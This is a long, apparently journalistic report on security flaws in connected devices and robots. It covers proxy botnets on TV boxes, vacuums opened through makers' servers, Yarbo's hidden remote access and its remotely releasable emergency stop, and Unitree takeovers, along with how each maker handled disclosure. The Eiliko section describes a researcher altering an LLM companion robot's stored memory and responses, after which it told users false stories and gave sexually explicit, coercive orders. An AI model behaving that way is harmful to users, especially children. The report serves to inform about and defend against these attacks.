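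The household can still be harmed, because strangers' use of its internet address can get that address put on blocklists. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 groups, including criminals and spies, using addresses it suspected belonged to one proxy company, NetNut.

Krebs lists the proxy services whose software Google found on XCPE devices:

- Honeygain, also known as AppSalt, which belongs to the Lithuanian company Oxylabs
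- NetNut, run by the listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies
- EarnFM, Traffmonetizer, Jaguar, LINKFOG, BMW/IPWeb and GaGaNode

Brundage also named Grass. Oxylabs did not respond to Krebs's request for comment. It had relaunched in October 2026 under the name Source after raising $130 million at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion. In an article Krebs published a year earlier, the founder of Grass had denied any connection with the maker of a different TV box that carried Grass's software.

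Finding a company's program on an infected box doesn't prove that the company knew how it got there. Some proxy services openly pay people to share their internet connections, and a criminal may be able to collect those payments for other people's boxes. But these services can also check where the connections come from, and a sudden supply of thousands of identical TV boxes should at least raise questions.

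### NetNut and the Popa botnet

On 2 July 2026 Google, the FBI, Lumen and others acted against NetNut's network, also known as the Popa botnet. Google estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices. NetNut recruited them largely through software for smart TVs and streaming boxes. Some devices had the software before they were sold, and others received it inside an app. The FBI seized hundreds of domains and said NetNut operated Popa.

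NetNut had been using Google accounts and services to control its malware, so Google could also act directly. It closed those accounts and had Play Protect warn users and disable apps that contained NetNut's software. Disabling the apps repaired some devices, which domain seizures can't do. But this works only where Play Protect is running, so it would not have helped on a box where XCPE had switched off the checks.

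Google believes the operation reduced NetNut's supply of devices "by millions". It was more cautious about the wider market because, after it acted against IPIDEA in January, proxy companies that lost devices bought capacity from competitors and resold it. Their customers might therefore notice little change. Many well-known proxy brands were already reselling NetNut's network under their own names. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google's finding that IPIDEA's software had helped add devices to BadBox 2.0, Aisuru and Kimwolf.

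A seizure can therefore increase demand for the devices that other operators still control. In *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026), Gavin Reid of HUMAN Security, which took part in the XCPE operation, argues that joint action still raises operators' costs and weakens their incentive to continue. Both effects are plausible. Cutting off more than a dozen malware families at once, as Google did in the XCPE case, should leave proxy companies with fewer places to buy replacements. But Google warned in November that operators quickly move to new malware or rival proxy software.

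### When the maker can't be asked for a repair

Device owners normally turn first to the manufacturer for a repair. In the XCPE case, the company best placed to send an over-the-air update was the one Google accused of installing the malware.

Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, suggests that owners disconnect a suspect box and ask the seller or manufacturer for clean firmware or a replacement. That may work if the brand has a second supplier. If Videostrong wrote the firmware, the owner would be asking the accused company for help and would have no practical way to check that the new version was clean.

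Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and from supplying software to other certified manufacturers. The ban should protect future buyers, but it gives up some of the leverage Google might have had to demand a clean update for current owners. Google may reasonably have decided that it could not trust such an update. By 8 November it had published no instructions for removing the malware. When The Record asked about removal, the head of Google's disruption team said that taking down the domains had cut the botnet's communications.

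That protection lasts only while criminals don't control the domains, and Arntz warns that other criminals could exploit the backdoor that remains. A remote clean-up like the FBI's deletion of KV would be harder because the main program reinstalls itself when the box restarts. Since August 2026 the operators had also been writing malware into the part of the storage that holds the system software.

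The remaining option is for owners to replace the box at their own expense, but it is hard to know which owners need to. Synthient warns that a model name on its list does not prove that a particular box is infected. A clean antivirus scan doesn't prove that a box is uninfected. Unplugging a karaoke machine is a minor loss, but a patient who relies on a telehealth device needs a replacement before unplugging it.

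The case also raises a problem for researchers, who usually tell a maker about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a fix. If the maker runs the backdoor, that warning lets it move its servers and destroy evidence. Researchers who find a hidden way into a robot fleet have to judge whether the maker is running it before they contact anyone. Undocumented remote access, which researchers have also found in robots, is weak evidence of bad intent because a careless support department can leave it behind. The evidence against Videostrong was much stronger, since the code hid from Google's tests and criminals were paying to use it.

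## Robot vacuums and companion robots opened through the maker's servers

Several robot makers seem to have accidentally given strangers access to their robots because the makers' servers lacked a check. Google, by contrast, accuses Videostrong of deliberately building a backdoor into its own products.

A maker's server has to check which device or app is connecting (authentication) and what it may access (authorisation). A robot vacuum proves its identity with a certificate or token, a piece of data issued by the maker, and the owner's app does much the same. If the server doesn't check whether that device or app is allowed to access a particular robot, one genuine certificate or token may give access to the whole fleet. A strong password doesn't prevent this, because the intruder never logs in to the owner's account. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026)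 quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State, who called one such case a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

### The Ecovacs hijackings of 2024

Within about a week in May 2024, intruders used a related weakness to take over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in homes in Minnesota, California and Texas. *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* (Tom's Guide) summarises ABC News Australia's investigation of the cases.

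Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum make a noise like a broken-up radio signal. In the Ecovacs app he saw that a stranger was using the camera and the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began moving again, and a voice from its speaker shouted racial slurs in front of his family. He then switched it off. The same day, another Deebot X2 chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while the intruders shouted abuse through its speaker. Five days later a third one, in El Paso, shouted slurs until its owners unplugged it.

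Swenson guessed that the intruders were teenagers playing a prank. He was more disturbed by what a quiet intruder could have seen, because the robot had been kept on the same floor as the main bedroom. All three known cases were discovered because the intruders made noise, so the true number could be much higher.

An Ecovacs representative blamed credential stuffing, in which an intruder tries passwords leaked from other websites. The company said it had found no evidence that its own systems had been breached. It had seen login attempts at 90 times the daily average, all from one device and location, and had blocked the address.

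A four-digit PIN also protected the camera and remote control, so Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* argues that a password alone should not have been enough. But in December 2023 the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had made public that only the phone app checked the PIN, not the robot or the server, so someone using other software could bypass it. Gizmodo remarked that the least Ecovacs could do was add a simple check on its servers before opening the video feed.

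A reused password and an unchecked PIN would explain how the intruders got in, but this is an inference. That would not fully explain why they still had access after Swenson changed his password, unless an earlier login stayed valid.

Ecovacs told ABC before November 2024 that it had fixed the PIN problem. Its *Security Advisory* (2024), dated 17 December, lists a new app version and a server change. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), from the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the same date for the cloud service fix. By then the flaw had been public for almost a year, and seven months had passed since the hijackings. PC Gamer reported that many owners had heard nothing from Ecovacs about the flaws.

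INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52327* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, rates the PIN flaw "medium" severity. Such severity scores describe the effect on one system and don't rise with the number of homes affected, so they are a poor guide to how urgently a maker should repair a whole fleet.

### DJI Romo: 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries

The other cases are demonstrations by researchers. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the DJI app communicated with the company's servers, then built his own app. When it connected, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded, according to DroneXL (2026).

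Azdoufal had used only his own vacuum's token. DJI's message broker accepted it as genuine but did not limit which machines' messages he could read. In nine minutes he collected more than 100,000 messages. He could get live video, sound and floor plans from strangers' homes, and internet addresses that showed roughly where the homes were. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and appeared too.

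He also told The Verge that he could steer the vacuums, and *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that he tried the controls and cameras with a friend. The 7,000 is therefore the number of machines he could reach, and he drove very few of them.

DJI said it had found the flaw itself during a routine review in late January 2026, and that two outside researchers reported it later. It sent out automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. A DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the problem, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting in, including the journalist's own. DroneXL explains that DJI had not applied the first patch to all of its servers. A maker can therefore believe it has fixed a flaw while some of its machines remain exposed.

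Azdoufal had also found a way to view his own vacuum's video without its PIN, and a more serious flaw that The Verge agreed not to describe. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), DJI said it had fixed the PIN flaw by late February and confirmed paying an unnamed researcher $30,000 for a single discovery. Azdoufal showed The Verge the email about the payment. In 2017 DJI had offered another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, $30,000 for finding exposed customer data, then threatened him with legal action.

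DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and said that researchers' tests accounted for most of the unusual activity. The company pointed out that it had always encrypted the traffic between the vacuums and its servers. The encryption gave little protection because the broker decrypted the messages before passing them to Azdoufal.

Buyers could hardly have foreseen the problem. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* lists the Romo's security credentials, including a European standard for connected consumer devices and the top "Diamond" rating from the American testing company UL Solutions. Buyers may learn little from such assessments about how a maker configures its servers from one month to the next.

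Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, worries that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find such flaws. Azdoufal is no beginner, but he found the missing ownership check by accident during a hobby project. A maker should assume that others have also found a flaw that can be discovered this way.

### Shark: a fleet larger than Mirai at its peak

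The Shark case involved far more machines. SharkNinja runs the message broker for its Shark robot vacuums on Amazon's cloud service, and the broker's settings did not tie each certificate to the vacuum that carried it. With the certificate from one vacuum, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 could read the messages of other vacuums in the same Amazon region and send them commands.

Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that a researcher watched one region for a day and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44 per cent) gave a reply linked to the feature that runs commands on the vacuum. Unlike home internet addresses, serial numbers don't change, so this is a much better count of devices than most botnet figures. It includes only vacuums online in that region that day, but the ones that replied still outnumbered the 600,000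 bots that Mirai had at its brief peak.

The researcher tested control only on two vacuums he had bought, of different models, so a reply from any other vacuum does not prove that it was open to takeover. Using the certificate from one of his vacuums, he gained full control of the other, moved it and watched its camera feed. The vacuums also stored maps of the home and the Wi-Fi password in readable form. An intruder might use that password to reach other equipment in the house, but only from within Wi-Fi range.

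SharkNinja took far longer than DJI to act, by the researcher's account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | tokay0 reports the flaw |
| 12 March | SharkNinja acknowledges the report |
| 27 April | The company says it is reviewing the flaw |
| 3 July | It promises a repair by 10 July |
| 13 July | With no repair in place, tokay0 publishes the findings |
| 20 July | SharkNinja repairs the flaw |

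He also says that the company played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it needed an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability" and took privacy and data security "incredibly seriously".

SharkNinja took 141 days to fix the flaw, the last seven of them after publication. Publicity probably sped up the repair, though the company may have been close to finishing anyway, since it had already missed its own deadline. Publication also alerted criminals that about 1.5 million vacuums might be open to attack. To reduce that risk, tokay0 withheld the attack code, according to CyberInsider.

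CyberInsider also reports that another Shark vacuum, with older firmware, had stricter permissions. The company may have started with the right permissions and lost them when it changed how it set up new machines. In that case the early models would have passed a security test, and only repeated testing would have caught the change.

### Pudu: a report that reached nobody

Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company, makes robots that carry food in restaurants or do cleaning and delivery work in hotels, offices and hospitals. On 12 August 2025 the researcher BobDaHacker found that its servers accepted any valid login token without checking whether the caller had any right to the robot. According to *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025), the researcher could see robots' past jobs, send them on new ones and change their settings. The post does not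 include a measured count of affected machines or describe moving a customer's robot.

The researcher wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams on the day of the discovery, and to more than 50 staff addresses on 21 August. After getting no reply, the researcher warned large customers, including Skylark Holdings, which has more than 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu answered within 48 hours and fixed the flaw two days later. In the original post, from 29 August, the researcher accused the company of ignoring the problem until it threatened sales.

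After a call with Pudu, the researcher corrected this on 3 September. The company said it had not received the first emails, had begun work as soon as it saw the report through other channels, and had contacted the researcher only when the repair was ready. The correction relies on Pudu's account, but it fits the speed of the repair, which would have been hard to prepare and test in two days.

The flaw stayed open for days because Pudu had no working address for security reports. It has since set one up. Unusually, Pudu's robots belong mostly to businesses, and a restaurant chain with thousands of branches can put more pressure on a supplier than the owner of one vacuum can.

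### Eiliko: changing what a robot remembers and says

Eiliko, a talking companion robot made by Energize Lab, uses a large language model to produce its replies, and the company keeps records of its conversations. In October 2026 The Verge reported that Azdoufal had gained access to these records. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, about 68,000 robots.

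The service had also used the conversations to build a profile of each user, including age, occupation, relationships and personality. More than 31,000 of the profiles were of children. One profile recorded that a woman felt isolated and had difficulty trusting her family, which a fraudster could exploit.

To test the access, a reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes. During the chat, Eiliko promised to keep the reporter's secrets. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

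With the reporter's agreement, Azdoufal then changed the robot's stored memory and how its language model responded. The robot got the reporter's name wrong, told a false story about both parents being killed in a car crash, and argued for a flat Earth. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. But in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive orders.

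Azdoufal said an attacker could change every Eiliko at once. He demonstrated a change on only one robot, so the fleet-wide claim is his judgement of what the access allowed. Energize Lab did not answer questions about the exposure, and it is not clear whether the cause was a missing ownership check or something broader.

This kind of takeover is harder to notice than a hijacked vacuum that shouts, because language models make false statements even without interference. A parent who heard Eiliko say something strange would probably blame the model. Restarting a camera clears Mirai, but restarting the toy may not help, because the altered memory is on the company's servers.

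### Repair on the server side

The FBI needed a warrant to delete the KV malware from routers, which were still vulnerable afterwards. SharkNinja closed the route to every Shark vacuum, including any that were switched off at the time, by narrowing the permissions in its own Amazon account. One change was enough because the whole fleet connected through the central broker that had exposed it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) confirms that owners had nothing to install.

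The work needed to fix the Ecovacs flaws depended on whether the fault was in the cloud service or in the robots. The CISA advisory lists a single date for the repair of the cloud service, but it lists new firmware for 20 models to fix a flaw in how the robots checked that they were talking to a genuine server. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* covers further flaws that could have let an attacker send malicious updates, and again each range of models needed its own version.

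| Flaw | Where the maker repaired it | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, missing ownership check | Server | Nothing |
| Shark, missing ownership check | Server | Nothing |
| Pudu, missing ownership check | Server | Nothing |
| Ecovacs, PIN for live video | Server and phone app | Update the app |
| Ecovacs Deebot X2 Omni, weak built-in password | Robot | Install new firmware |

The built-in password had been public since December 2023, and Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2025) announced the fix in November 2025. The password was a less urgent problem because an intruder needed physical access to the robot. The company pushed the update to all active users, but they still had to install it.

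A repair on the server reaches the robots quickly, so most of the delay comes from the maker. Pudu had to receive the report, and SharkNinja had to decide that it mattered. Owners can't speed this up and usually can't make the repair themselves. They can only take the robot offline, which also means losing the app.

Closing the route doesn't recover floor plans or conversations that an intruder has already copied. On a robot like Eiliko, the maker would also have to find the altered memories and restore the old ones, which is possible only if it kept earlier copies. If SharkNinja changed only permissions, its vacuums can still run commands that arrive through the broker, and an intruder who got into the company's Amazon account could use that feature.

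Outsiders also can't easily tell whether criminals gained access before researchers did. Mirai's bots could be detected by their scans, but an intruder who uses a maker's broker leaves traces mainly in the maker's logs. DJI examined its records and reported no misuse. There is no public evidence of criminal use in Shark's case, but that is weak reassurance unless the company kept detailed logs and checked them.

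Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a public database of robot flaws that a hacking group launched on 2 December 2026. Only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of the entries for AI software. Makers may have fixed some of the others without anyone recording it, which can easily happen when a maker changes only its own servers. Until July 2026, Unitree's cloud service lacked the same check and gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer. A related flaw affected Yarbo's robot mower, which has blades.

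## Yarbo: a robot mower that could be restarted after an emergency stop

Yarbo's yard robot weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) and can carry blades, so a hijacked one could do more physical harm than a hijacked robot vacuum. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris published flaws that let him drive these robots from another continent. He also said that an intruder could restart one after someone had pressed its emergency stop.

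### The machine and the demonstration

Yarbo is the trade name of Hanyang Tech, a Shenzhen company. Its robot runs on tank treads and costs about $5,000, and owners attach a mower, snowblower, leaf blower or trimmer to it. The mower attachment has two cutting discs with five blades each, according to Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), and the robot has a camera on each of its four sides.

Makris, who was in Germany, demonstrated the flaws to Sean Hollister, a reporter at The Verge. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes watching him interrupt a robot mowing in upstate New York and steer it with an on-screen joystick. Makris could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister visited two homes in California to check, and both owners confirmed the details.

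One of them, Matt Petach, let the pair use his robot for a test. Hollister was the only person at the house, while Petach and Makris joined by video call. Makris took over the robot, and Hollister lay down in its path to see whether it would stop. The robot climbed onto him and pinned him until Makris backed it off from nearly 6,000 miles away.

They had kept the blades off and run the robot in reverse so that the treads would reach Hollister first. The test showed that a stranger could drive the robot onto a person and that nothing on board prevented it in those conditions. One run in reverse with the blades off can't prove Kaspersky's broader conclusion that the robot has no hardwired protection against obstacles at all. The robot could, for example, have a cut-off that acts only when the blades are spinning.

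### Remote support that owners couldn't see

Every Yarbo robot had the same administrator password, much like the cameras that Mirai hijacked. If an owner changed it, the next software update restored the default.

A shared password is less dangerous when a home router blocks uninvited connections, but Yarbo's remote support bypassed this protection. The robot opened a connection to the company's servers and kept it open, and a technician could log in to the robot through this "tunnel". Such access can spare the owner of a heavy machine from shipping it for repair, but Yarbo's version did not appear in the owner's settings. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a notice from the hacker group through which Makris published his findings, describes it as undocumented and able to survive both a factory reset and ordinary updates. If an owner deleted the files, the robot restored them.

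Yarbo said the robot restored deleted files to protect important services from accidents. That is plausible, but restoring the files left owners unable to close a channel that strangers could also use.

The third weakness was in the message broker. Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported it to the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, which published *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) on 11 June. Every copy of the Yarbo app contained the same broker login, and, as with the DJI and Shark vacuums, the broker did not check who owned each robot. Anyone with a valid login could monitor the whole fleet and send commands to any robot. CISA notes that removing the shared login would not have been enough, because a single stolen customer login would still have given access to every robot.

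CISA rated the shared login 9.8 out of 10 for severity, while AHA! rated the hidden support access only 7.2. The lower score is based on the assumption that an intruder first needs an administrator's password, which is normally a serious obstacle, but one password worked on all of these robots. AHA! notes that the flaws together allowed "fleet-wide compromise". The scoring system doesn't capture this because it rates each flaw separately, and it also can't account for the physical danger of the mower's blades.

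### 6,000 robots or 11,000

Fox News put the number of affected robots in Makris's report at roughly 6,000, while Hollister wrote that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. Both accounts date from 7 May, so sales growth can't explain the difference. Counting the same device more than once, which inflates many botnet figures, is also an unlikely cause because each robot has a fixed serial number.

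The smaller figure may be older. Makris had studied the robot's software in April and may have written his report before he finished tracking the robots. A robot appears on the broker only when it is switched on, and some mowers would have been in storage in early spring. Alternatively, 6,000 may be the number of robots online at one time, and 11,000 the number that had appeared at some point. The smaller figure could also cover only some regions, since Makris's map of the United States and Europe showed about 5,400 robots.

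Nobody has published an explanation for the difference, but the larger figure better reflects the size of the whole fleet. Yarbo reports more than 10,000 users, according to the security company ZeroPath (2026). A repair has to reach all of their robots, including those that were in storage when Makris counted.

### What the emergency stop was meant to guarantee

An emergency stop should halt the machine immediately and keep it halted until someone at the machine decides otherwise. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a deliberate action at the button itself to release the stop. Releasing it must not start the machine, which needs a separate start command.

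The second guarantee matters because people go closer to a machine once it has stopped. Someone who has pressed the stop button may reach under the mower to clear a branch, relying on the blades to stay still.

Yarbo's robot has a large red stop button. Makris reports that the button halts the robot, but that an intruder can then send a command that unlocks it. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) describes this as re-arming the mower. So the second guarantee fails, and the person standing next to the robot has no way of knowing.

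The evidence for this is thinner than for the rest of the case. Hollister describes no test in which someone pressed the button and Makris restarted the robot, and the later articles repeat Makris's statement. Yarbo accepted his "core technical findings" but has not mentioned the emergency stop in its security notices. The claim is still probably right, because Makris had studied the robot's software and everything Hollister checked turned out to be true.

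### Stops in hardware and in software

A hardware stop button is part of the circuit that powers the motors. Pressing it breaks the circuit, and a mechanical catch holds the circuit open until someone twists or pulls the button. The onboard computer may still be running and accepting an intruder's commands, but no current reaches the blades, however weak the robot's passwords are.

In a software stop, the button only sends a signal to the computer. A program reads the signal, halts the motors and records that the robot is stopped. Any command that clears this record lets the robot move again. An intruder with administrator access can also change the program that reads the button, so even the button's ability to stop the robot depends on the computer's security.

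Some designs combine the two. The button cuts the power through a relay, an electrically operated switch, but the computer can close the relay again. Owners can't tell this design from a pure hardware stop by pressing the button. There is no public account of how Yarbo wired its stop, but if Makris is right, it can't be a pure hardware stop, because no remote command could restore power through an open circuit.

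Software stops are cheap and can bring a machine to rest gently. A remote release is also convenient, since a Yarbo can mow up to 25,000 square metres and the owner may be a long walk away. One owner Hollister met had bought the robot because climbing his steep garden hurt his legs. But a person indoors with a phone can't be sure that nobody is touching the blades. A family member could release the stop while someone is touching them, so better login security would not fully solve the problem.

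Cutting the power to some machines can cause an accident. A walking robot may fall over, and a car may lose its steering. A mower on tank treads is much easier to stop safely, provided its brakes hold on a slope without power. There seems to be no good safety reason to let anyone release its emergency stop remotely.

Yarbo could partly fix a software-based emergency stop with an update that lets only the button release it. Ordinary commands could then no longer release the stop, but an intruder with administrator access could undo the update. Full protection would probably require new wiring in each robot, which the company can't install over the internet.

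Even a perfect hardware stop works only if someone can reach it. Hollister was alone and underneath the machine, so he depended on Makris being willing to reverse it. Someone in that position needs protection that works without a button, such as a sensor that cuts power to the blades when the robot tilts or is lifted.

### From defending remote access to promising its removal

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026. He found no address for security reports, and customer support told him remote access was a safe feature that engineers used only to diagnose faults. "Your Yarbo remains completely secure and under your exclusive control," the company wrote. It later told The Verge that outsiders couldn't reach its diagnostic system.

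On 7 May, 25 days after that first contact, Makris published his findings without the usual wait for a fix. He argued that Yarbo had built the access deliberately and would not change it without public pressure. The timing supports his argument, because Yarbo had spent those weeks defending the feature, and its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed the findings and apologised the day after publication.

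In a statement on 8 May, Kohlmann also said that the company had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the administrator passwords (Yarbo, 2026). But Yarbo still planned to keep remote access for its own staff, with the owner's permission and a log of each use. In *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, Hollister (2026) pointed out that the company had already falsely claimed that only authorised staff could get in.

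On 9 May, Yarbo's spokespeople said that removing remote access completely would make it harder to help customers with safety and connection problems. Two days later Kohlmann changed course and pledged that only owners who asked for remote access would have it on their robots, as Hollister (2026) reports in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*. The robot would probably store a set-up program that would do nothing until the owner started it, then open a single temporary connection. This would preserve most of the benefit the spokespeople had described, since owners who want help could still ask for it.

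### What Yarbo has repaired

Yarbo has since published two undated progress reports. In the first, it said it had retired the old shared password and revoked the shared credentials for the tunnels. In the second, it announced separate credentials for each robot and an ownership check on the broker.

| Weakness | Repair that Yarbo reports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator password, which updates restored | Old password no longer valid | Whether every robot now has its own |
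| Hidden remote support access | Tunnel credentials revoked, server connections disabled | Whether the opt-in version has replaced it on the robots |
| Shared broker login and missing ownership check | Separate credentials and permissions, with firmware 3.13.11 and app 3.18.6 | How many owners have installed both |
| Emergency stop that a remote command can release | None mentioned | Whether Yarbo has changed anything |

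The evidence for these repairs comes from Yarbo itself, and there seems to be no published independent test of them. On 2 July, Kaspersky still found it unclear whether the company had fixed everything. CISA's advisory of 11 June described the broker's ownership check as still to come in a "May 2026 update", so the check may have arrived later than planned.

Outside testing has also become harder. Kohlmann said that each robot would get a unique administrator password, which Yarbo would not give to owners. This is a sensible defence against intruders, but it also prevents owners from checking whether the tunnel has been removed. Kohlmann suggested that Makris might be able to check the changes. Such a check would be more useful to owners than another progress report.

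Yarbo let worried owners keep their robots offline but asked them to connect briefly for the new firmware. A robot that never reconnects keeps the old version. Putting the mower on a guest network, as is usually advised, protects the owner's other equipment, but the mower stays online and an intruder may still be able to reach it.

By 11 June, CISA had received no reports of criminals using the flaws it listed. This is only mildly reassuring, because in May Yarbo was still promising better logs of remote access.

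Yarbo is also a small part of the market. In September 2026 researchers disclosed 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers, and some of these flaws allowed remote control of a mower. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an intruder could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts. The number of mowers may differ from the number of accounts, but Mammotion's fleet is probably many times the size of Yarbo's.

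## Unitree and Ghost Robotics: walking robots open to takeover from nearby

A year before Andreas Makris remotely controlled Yarbo's mowers from Germany, he and Kevin Finisterre found a similar hidden support channel in a robot dog made by Unitree. The Chinese company's four-legged and humanoid robots are cheap enough for university laboratories and some private buyers. Researchers have since published several more ways to take over Unitree robots. An attacker within Bluetooth range can start two of these, and the researchers who found them called both wormable.

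### The Go1's hidden tunnel

Unitree's Go1, a robot dog sold to consumers, launched another company's remote access service each time it started. The service opened a tunnel through the owner's router. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), anyone with the right access key could use the tunnel to control the dog and reach other devices on its network. Unitree had not documented the service or asked owners whether they wanted it.

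Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported that a public web interface showed where the robot dogs were. Strangers could watch the camera of any dog that was online without logging in. To take full control, they also needed the onboard computer's password, which was easy to guess if the owner had kept the default. Makris and Finisterre tested this only on each other's dogs, but they found that dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

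Unitree received its first warning over Twitter in December 2023, when the backdoor was only suspected. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. Unitree revoked the key on 23 March without announcing it, two days after publication and almost sixteen months after the first warning.

Unitree said it had shut the service down completely. But the program was still on every dog, and AHA! warned that the exposure would return if anyone issued a new key. Owners had to log in to the onboard computer to disable the program.

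The chair of the U.S. House committee on China called the backdoor intentional, but Makris told Axios he couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or "sloppy programming". Unitree said such services were common in robots, and Yarbo's tunnel seems to support this. It also said hackers had obtained the key illegally and changed data and programs on users' machines. If Unitree meant the two researchers, the machines belonged to them, and Axios mentions no other intruder.

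### UniPwn: one key for four models

On 20 September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth link used to connect a new Unitree robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. Every robot encrypted this link with the same key, which Makris had already published in July. The robots also ran commands hidden in the network name or password they received, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

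The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to the U.S. government's vulnerability database, NVD (2025), the four models share common firmware, so one mistake in the set-up program affected all of them. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

Unitree handled this report badly. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first wrote on 14 May, and the company replied on 20 July that a repair might take years. It then stopped answering. The repair may have been difficult partly because the phone app and the robots both depended on the shared key. Changing it in only one of them would have left customers unable to set up their robots.

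Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. On 7 October, AHA! found that recent updates had not closed the flaw. Unitree does not seem to have published a repair date for each model. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) includes a still from a Benn Jordan video that shows commands running through the Wi-Fi password. The caption doesn't give the robot's software version, so the robot may have missed an update.

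### More flaws and a more responsive maker

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while two of its Chinese competitors had not done so by December. In a demonstration for the article, Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in front of the reporter. After about a minute, a light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and it stopped obeying its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

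Robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Qiao that about 80 per cent of Unitree's four-legged robots in 2024 went into research, education and consumer use. Unitree often shipped them with remote login and low-level motor control switched on, because developers want both. Car makers usually turn these functions off before sale.

Flaws continued to turn up in the Go2. In February 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two that he had found with a colleague, one in software version 1.1.7 and the other in 1.1.11 (*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, 2026). In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another, rated 9.4 out of 10, in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with no known exploitation. A Go2 owner who installed updates promptly could still have had a vulnerable robot at the end of that year.

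Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1, a humanoid that costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (40 kilograms). On 27 August 2026 he published two ways to take full control of the computer that moves it. One required a connection to the robot's network and exploited poor checks on files sent to its chatbot. The other, which he called UniBLEed, worked from within Bluetooth range.

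By this time each G1 had its own set-up key, which suggests that Unitree had stopped relying on the shared key of 2025, at least on this model. A nearby stranger could get the key only in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it, but it did so for any logged-in customer without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, an intruder could exploit a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth program.

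INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the G1 EDU, the version sold to developers, as affected with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree treats the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other models, though some reports said they affected any G1.

Disclosure went much better this time than in 2025, when Unitree was silent, though this is one researcher's experience. Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May, and Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before he published. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the company paid Laflamme $5,000 and that he thought the cooperation close to ideal. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700, perhaps because it counted later payments.

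### How far "wormable" goes

The researchers who found UniPwn warned of "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". The demonstration they described to IEEE Spectrum only rebooted a robot, so it showed a takeover without showing that it could spread. Laflamme tested UniBLEed between two G1s in one room and showed that one robot can infect another. A test with two robots can't show how many others a hijacked robot would reach in ordinary use.

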